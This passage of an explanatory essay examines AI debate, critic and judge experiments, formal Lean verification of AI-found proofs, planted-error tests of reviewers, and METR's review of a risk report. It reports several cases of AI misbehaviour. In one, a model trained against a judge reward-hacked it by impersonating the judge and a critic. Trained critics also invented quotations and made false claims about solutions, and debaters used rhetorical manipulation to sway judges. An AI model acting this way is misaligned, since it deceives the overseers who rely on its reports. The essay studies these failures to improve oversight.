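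The critic and the judge also came from the same family of models in every pair, and the critic was a copy of the proposer. A reader of the post suggested testing critics from other families, which might object to different things. Many of the critics' failures were ones that a copy seems likely to share with the proposer. On the logic puzzles, a critic that endorsed a wrong answer had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against it, without checking whether the rule fitted all the examples.

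### Whether rebuttals add anything

In these experiments, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who also read the later speeches, even though the 2018 proposal relies mainly on the exchange of replies to narrow a dispute to something the judge can settle. For the three pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of the problems. For the small Qwen pair, adding the later speeches changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but did not improve the judge's score.

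So one independent criticism gave the whole benefit of debate with less effort. But the problems were short enough for a single objection to point directly to the error. In a debate about a thousand-page proof, the debaters would need the replies to locate the error, and if the argument were obfuscated, the critic couldn't find the error to begin with.

In a comment on the post, Julian Michael questioned whether the set-up counted as debate. He called it "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help, and argued that research on oversight should test AIs that are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates weren't adversarial. Their figures therefore come from debates between an honest proposer and a critic with no reason to hide what it thinks, which is the easiest case for trusting an answer because the critic raised no objection.

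### Training against a judge

Training a model to win a judge's approval makes the judge's task harder, as Wen and colleagues found in experiments on human readers. Early attempts to train models for debate used stories that the judge couldn't see. One in 2023 produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate.

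*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests training on hard competition mathematics. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge ruled eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of rulings in its favour. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

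When the model trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. The model had learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

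By the end of training, this judge's acceptance of an answer had become much weaker evidence that the answer was correct, although the judge hadn't changed. A developer who had measured its false acceptance rate before training would have kept using a figure that no longer applied.

In the debate version, the same model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The critic's reward was the share of rulings that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

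The two-point difference in peak accuracy is small, and it comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more, because nobody has an answer key for a question like the bridge, so the developer couldn't tell when to stop training.

### A critic that never stays silent

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned no reward for conceding, and by the end it rarely conceded, so training did not make it honest. It learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The judge seldom accepted the quibbles in a majority of its rulings.

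This balance depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each criticism. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. When the solver could reply, the judge stayed more reliable and the solver ended up more accurate, nearly matching its accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Early tests with the normal judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal, consistent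 with the results of Elasky and colleagues. A rebuttal seems to help when the judge can't recognize a false objection on its own.

The Google DeepMind researchers compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that work, the solver became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable, rejecting more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack them all in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic often began by saying that the solution appeared correct, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the solver could no longer answer.

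The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems before training, so they limited how long it could reason, and it had less to learn about both solving and criticising. The word limits in the Google DeepMind study may also matter. In both experiments, though, the solver improved while the critic learned at least some bad habits. That is unacceptable for a judge who wants to know whether a particular solution is right, although a developer who only wants better solutions might accept it.

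It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by drawing 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then calculating which solutions would win if each side could pick its best from several attempts. Choosing solutions solely by whether the judge approved them sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this on programming problems and formal proofs, but picking the critic's strongest objections didn't significantly improve accuracy further. The Google DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Arcadia's main analysis covered only 28 problems. Choosing among ready-made solutions also can't produce tricks as thorough as impersonating the judge, so a critic that was adequate in this experiment might not be adequate in real training.

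### People as judges

Most of these judges were AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development that few non-specialists know about, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, whereas the judges in the 2023 experiments began with no strong opinion.

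After people read a debate between two copies of Opus, the share of them who chose the true statement rose from 41% to 58%, so 42% still chose the false one. Among people who read a consultancy, the share who chose the true statement barely changed, from 51% to 49%. The debate group had started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, and the two groups finished only nine points apart.

AI judges gave less consistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of similar models, correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than incorrect minorities adopted the right one. Mixed groups showed the opposite pattern. Agreement among several copies of one model is weak evidence, because a copy that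 was right may have changed its answer during the discussion.

People also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical technique: stressing a favourable point early, adding length, or using logical fallacies or professional jargon. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, while the facts of the story stayed the same.

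Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used the technique. They therefore differed by about 17 points between debates in which the culprit's accuser used it and debates in which the innocent suspect's accuser did. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone because few people saw each one.

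The average probably overstates what such techniques achieve when a debater uses them untested. Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated debate on six AI models and kept only those that moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. Training a model against a judge would select arguments in a similar way, so the average may be a fair guide to that case. The study also covered only four stories, and the other side never adapted its style. If both debaters used the same techniques, the effects might partly cancel out.

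### What a critic's silence is worth

When a critic is free to agree, we can measure how informative its agreement is. The next table uses the critics' verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, before the judge decided. The last two columns assume even starting odds.

| Critic | Wrong answers endorsed | Right answers endorsed | Confidence that an endorsed answer is right | Confidence that a disputed answer is wrong |
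|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 97% | 66% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 95% | 78% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 96% | 64% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 84% | 69% | 79% |

An objection from any of these critics was stronger evidence than the lack of one, because they seldom reported errors that weren't there but missed many real ones. If only one answer in ten were right, the Gemini critic's approval would raise the probability that an answer was right to 33%, and the Opus critic's would raise it to 17%.

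Whether a critic's failure to find errors adds anything to the judge's own examination depends on how often each accepts wrong programs. Qwen3.5-122B endorsed far fewer wrong programs than its judge accepted alone, so its endorsement was much stronger evidence of correctness than the judge's own acceptance. The gpt-oss critic endorsed 53% of wrong programs, while its judge alone accepted 40%. This critic's endorsement would have added little if the judge had also found no error, and would have been a poor reason for the judge to drop an objection of its own.

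These figures all come from problems with short answers and a definite solution. A critic that can quote a text the judge hasn't read may deserve more trust when it raises no objection, at least about what the text contains. A critic of an obfuscated argument may know more than it can demonstrate, so it would be better to ask for its verdict than to count the errors it can name.

The Google DeepMind researchers found a gap of this kind even in ordinary mathematics. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it learned only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic's opinion may therefore be better evidence than the judge's impression of who won, but only while the critic has no stake in the result.

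A critic that gains from every rejection will almost always object, so the judge has to assess how strong its objections are. If a capable critic can offer only a quibble about wording, that suggests it found nothing better, provided it had enough room to explain a real error and the judge could have recognised one. If it attacks every solution in the same harsh terms, as in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, neither its objections nor its opening remark that the solution appears correct helps the judge tell whether the solution is right.

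## Formal proofs, planted errors and other stronger checks

A critic's approval is hard to weigh when nobody knows how many errors the critic misses. Some mathematical arguments largely avoid this problem because a computer can check every step by fixed rules and misses almost no errors. For other arguments, an experimenter can measure a critic's miss rate by planting errors and counting how many the critic finds.

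### How a computer checks every step

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a mathematical proof, which Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. A proof is a list of formal statements. Each is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". To check B, a reader only has to find those two statements earlier in the list, without knowing what A and B mean or why anyone would want to prove them. Mathematicians don't write their papers this way because the lists would be far too long, but length is much less of a problem for a computer.

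Lean works on a similar principle, although it uses a different logical foundation. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes how much easier such proofs have become to produce. People spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. A new proof can also cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

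A proof checker such as Lean would catch the error in the false proof that 1 = 2. The proof assumes that a = b and later cancels a − b from both sides of an equation. To do this in Lean, the writer would have to cite a theorem that permits cancelling any nonzero factor, and then prove that a − b isn't zero. The writer can't prove this because a = b, so Lean rejects the step. Lean checks a theorem's conditions every time the theorem is used, whereas a pupil may not notice that one is missing.

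Every proof must pass a small program inside Lean called the kernel, so a judge can trust the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Nobody knows exactly how often the kernel would pass a flawed proof. Suppose it would pass one flawed proof in 10,000, and only 1% of the proofs an AI submits are sound. By Bayes' theorem, a proof that passes would still be 99% likely to be sound. None of the human or AI judges in earlier experiments missed errors rarely enough to overcome such poor starting odds.

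### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, whereas Arora had once imagined a proof of several thousand pages. The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof the next day.

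Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, asks four questions. The table shows how the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in the certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Who or what can answer it | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | People who read it | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib |
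| Does the code compile? | A computer | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A computer | Two independent tools found that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly |
| Is the proof valid? | Proof checkers | Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it |

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of them, nanoda, checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. In separate checks recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The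 axiom check matters because a writer could otherwise "prove" anything by quietly adding it as an axiom. Rubinstein has since confirmed a shorter version of the proof, of about 76,000 lines.

Passing several checkers is much better evidence that a proof is correct than passing several readings by the same reviewer, because a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another that someone else wrote in a different programming language. But a flaw in Lean's logic would affect all the checkers.

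Proof checkers can themselves be faulty. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, describes a short burst of bugs discovered in the kernel and in other checkers during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hadn't seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but still wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof too.

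One can then ask what guarantees the proof about con-leche. DeMillo and Lipton call this the problem of regress and count it among three fatal faults of automated proof, along with specification and utility. But the regress ends, because con-leche's guarantee is relative to set theory, whose axioms most mathematicians already accept. Someone who doubts the Riemann proof on this ground would have to doubt much other mathematics too.

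The Riemann case also counts against DeMillo and Lipton's view that a theorem earns belief only after people have absorbed it. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" within about a day, when hardly anybody could have understood the argument. Understanding it is taking much longer. By November 22, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining how the proof works for the Riemann hypothesis itself, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that the draft did not prove outright. Mathematicians who want to use the new ideas elsewhere need that explanation, but a judge can decide whether the theorem is true without it.

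That judge still relies on other people. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). By Friedman's strict standard, mathematicians don't know that a theorem is true until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves. Most readers do rely on authority, like Fantl's student, who knows a theorem from the professor's word. But this authority is unusually easy to test, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. The official has no comparable way to test what an AI says about a bridge.

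Finding no errors in a formal proof therefore justifies believing that the argument is sound. Premise 2 holds because the check covers every step and almost never misses an error, and premise 4 holds because a valid proof establishes its theorem. Only premise 5 still depends on human judgement.

### Proving something other than what was meant

Xena gives an example of this danger. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone writing this in Lean might naturally state it for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

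People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem weaker are more dangerous. If the writer had accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4, an argument that Fermat found would prove the statement. Lean would accept the proof, and someone who didn't read the statement would think it proved the whole theorem.

The main statement in the Riemann proof is fairly safe from this, because it is short and many experts have read it. Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Those statements come from the release itself, not from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines clause by clause and tests what would happen without each clause. In two of the statements, a strict inequality excludes zeros of the functions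 that the hypothesis isn't about. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" would have made those statements false. Rubinstein also explains why the formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by the hypotheses.

Twenty lines are easy to read, but some statements are much longer because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of its own. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of that formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. As of a November post on the Xena blog, the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the most irregular members of the list.

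That author thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definitions had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and a proof impossible. But if they described one of the groups so loosely that other groups also fit, the theorem would be weaker and perhaps easier to prove, so the successful proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

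The simplest mismatch is a Lean file that doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had this gap. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who learned only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code verifies the proof of the full conjecture.

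### Nielsen's objection to a counterexample

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the Connes rigidity conjecture, with a Lean proof of about 37,000 lines. A group is a structure that describes symmetries, and mathematicians can associate an algebra with any group. Different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if the groups meet two conditions, known as ICC and Kazhdan's property (T). OpenAI's AI constructed two different groups that produce the same algebra and gave a proof that both meet the conditions.

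The next day J. L. Nielsen, of the University of Kansas, argued in a paper that the counterexample fails. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Nielsen traced the construction through the code and found two independent reasons for the failure. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, Nielsen argues that one of the two groups neither is ICC nor has property (T). In an ICC group, every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are roughly the versions of that element seen from elsewhere in the group. Nielsen says that the original group contains non-identity elements that commute with everything, so each has only one conjugate, and that the lemmas in OpenAI's code that establish ICC apply to a transformed object, not to the original group.

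As 梦晨 reports Nielsen's objection, the code's definition of property (T) might differ from Kazhdan's, OpenAI might have claimed the result for the whole group when the proof covers only part of it, or the group in the code might not be the one OpenAI described in words. Nielsen did not claim that Lean accepted an invalid step.

If the final theorem states that two different groups with both properties have the same algebra, the last explanation wouldn't rescue the conjecture, because any such pair refutes it, however badly somebody has described the groups in English. The second explanation would also have to show up in the theorem's statement, since Lean wouldn't accept a proof about part of a group as a proof about all of it. So the counterexample's validity would depend mainly on whether the definitions of the two properties and of the algebra match the usual ones. Reading those definitions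 takes much less work than following 37,000 lines.

Nielsen also wrote both objections as Lean proofs, and they compiled. Unless Lean has a flaw, OpenAI's proof that a group is ICC and Nielsen's proof that a group isn't must be about different groups or use different definitions. Lean can't check which of them matches the conjecture. Premise 5 applies to Nielsen's objection as much as to OpenAI's proof.

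MathWorld, a mathematical reference site, cites OpenAI's counterexample as valid and uses an infinite family of such groups to answer a later question by the mathematician Sorin Popa. This suggests the result has been well received, but it doesn't answer Nielsen's points. A direct reply would compare the definitions in the code with Connes's, or show where Nielsen's version of the group differs from OpenAI's.

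### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that, under certain conditions, some quantity in a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI released a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that they contain different arguments.

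They begin with a simple example in which someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factorisation gives −1. When a user asked GPT-6 to translate this argument into Lean, it found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and gave a valid proof. The theorem was true and the formal proof was correct, but the user's original argument was still wrong.

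The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code also differ in two more technical ways. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives, which measure how rapidly another function changes. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it proves less than the lemma claims. The paper and the code also bound the effect of pressure differently. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies.

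This is a natural result of how AI translates proofs. The AI tries a formal version, checks whether Lean accepts it, and revises it if not. It succeeds if it proves the theorem, whether it translates a step faithfully, repairs it, or replaces it with a different argument. If the original argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding another. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers the worst cases, so we can't infer from it how often a good translator would go wrong in practice.

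They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. Hales also lists the theorem among those that now have formal proofs. Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the reader needs. The formal proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether such a flow exists, but anyone who uses the lemma with four derivatives in another paper is relying on a claim that the cited Lean result doesn't establish.

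Prose proofs without a Lean version have less protection against errors. None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October after the sign error had Lean code. Only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but this count may understate the error rate because it reflects only the errors that readers have found so far.

AI can help check prose proofs too. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. Checking a specific objection took a few minutes, whereas certifying all the proofs in a paper could have taken weeks. But Castillo-Ramirez doesn't conclude that the other papers are correct, because the AI may have missed mistakes in them. Finding out how many it misses would require testing it on papers whose mistakes are already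 known.

### Planting errors to measure a judge

The same approach would work for the official. A city engineer could collect sound arguments about bridges and alter a step in half of them so that the conclusion no longer follows. The official would then examine all the arguments, mixed together, without knowing which had been altered. The share of altered arguments that the official passes is an estimate of the miss rate. The engineer also has to count how many sound arguments pass, because an official who rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero without distinguishing sound arguments from altered ones.

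Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the official misses 6 errors in 30, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Even if the official catches all 30, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% would take 299 altered arguments with no misses. A test that long may be worthwhile for an AI judge that will review thousands of arguments, but few people would complete it.

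Planted errors can also show roughly how many genuine errors remain in a long report. Suppose the engineer plants 20 errors in an AI's report on the city's bridges, and reviewers find 18 of them along with 9 errors that nobody planted. If they also found 90% of the genuine errors, the report had about ten, and about one remains. This estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to find as the genuine ones.

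*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of material for such tests, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Each question comes with long solutions in which experts have either confirmed the reasoning or marked where it goes wrong. Researchers can therefore tell whether a judge found the actual error or rejected the solution for a mistaken reason. On some of the tasks, human experts did better than the best AI model that Recchia and colleagues tested.

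The miss rate for planted errors may understate how often people miss real ones. Altering one step of a sound argument often leaves a contradiction elsewhere. If the engineer changes the strength of the steel in step 12 and forgets that step 23 uses the old figure, the official can catch the contradiction without knowing anything about steel. An AI that is honestly mistaken about the steel will probably use the same wrong figure throughout. People who know they are being tested may also read more suspiciously than usual.

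Selection is a greater problem. Suppose that nine in ten planted errors are arithmetic slips, which the official always catches, and the tenth is an unjustified assumption about fatigue in old metal, which the official never catches. The measured miss rate is 10%, which is accurate only for that mixture of errors. An AI that has learned which arguments this official approves will make only the second kind of error, so all of its flawed arguments will pass.

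In a tougher test, the engineer would reward another AI for each planted error that the judge misses, then measure the judge's miss rate on the errors that AI has learned to plant. This would better show how the judge performs against an AI trying to deceive it. It still wouldn't guarantee a maximum miss rate, because a more capable AI might find an error that this one never tried. The engineer would have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, preferably using an AI other than the one whose arguments the official will read.

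### Judging proposals with no answer key

Researchers can't plant errors in every kind of argument. An AI safety research proposal may contain no false statements and still be a poor idea, because researchers would learn little from the experiment or the problem doesn't matter. For such work, they can compare a judge's choices with those of experts, although the experts may be wrong too.

Baig, Joren and Benton did this in *TASTE* (August 2026). AI models chose between the proposals in 92 pairs, and the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree with the labels 77% of the time. If the labels are right and each proposal is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the model's preference justifies only 60% confidence in its choice.

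Even the 60% is a little uncertain. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 26, and the score came from the best of the models tested, not one chosen in advance. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reported a rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly below half doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers bad proposals. But the rerun gives no sign that stronger models have become better at this task.

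These models belong to a generation of AI that can produce proofs of famous conjectures. TASTE is a reason not to treat that success as evidence of good judgement in general, for example when a laboratory is considering using one to review safety research. In mathematics, an AI can use a proof checker to find out at once whether its argument works, and it can try again thousands of times. There is no such quick and reliable check for a research proposal, either during training or afterwards. A positive review from a judge that performs near chance should hardly change anyone's opinion of a proposal, however detailed its reasons are.

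### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies' arguments that their own models are safe are among the hardest to check. They combine experiments, descriptions of safeguards and predictions about how a model will behave in situations that haven't happened yet. Lean can't check them, and nobody has a large set of similar arguments with known outcomes to measure how often a reviewer misses errors.

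Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

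METR therefore accepted the conclusion without accepting that Anthropic's argument established it. This difference affects when the conclusion has to be reconsidered. A city might find the AI's forty-step argument about an old bridge's steel unconvincing and still decide that the bridge is safe because the new trams are light. That is a good reason to open the line, but the city would have to reconsider if it bought heavier trams. Likewise, limited capability gives less reason for confidence as models become more capable, whereas good evidence about a model's aims might have lasted longer.

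The review also addresses premise 2. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, so it did not treat finding no serious danger as strong evidence that there was none. It based its judgement instead on something it could assess better.

METR saw some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have checked every sentence without learning this, as with the missing corrosion report.
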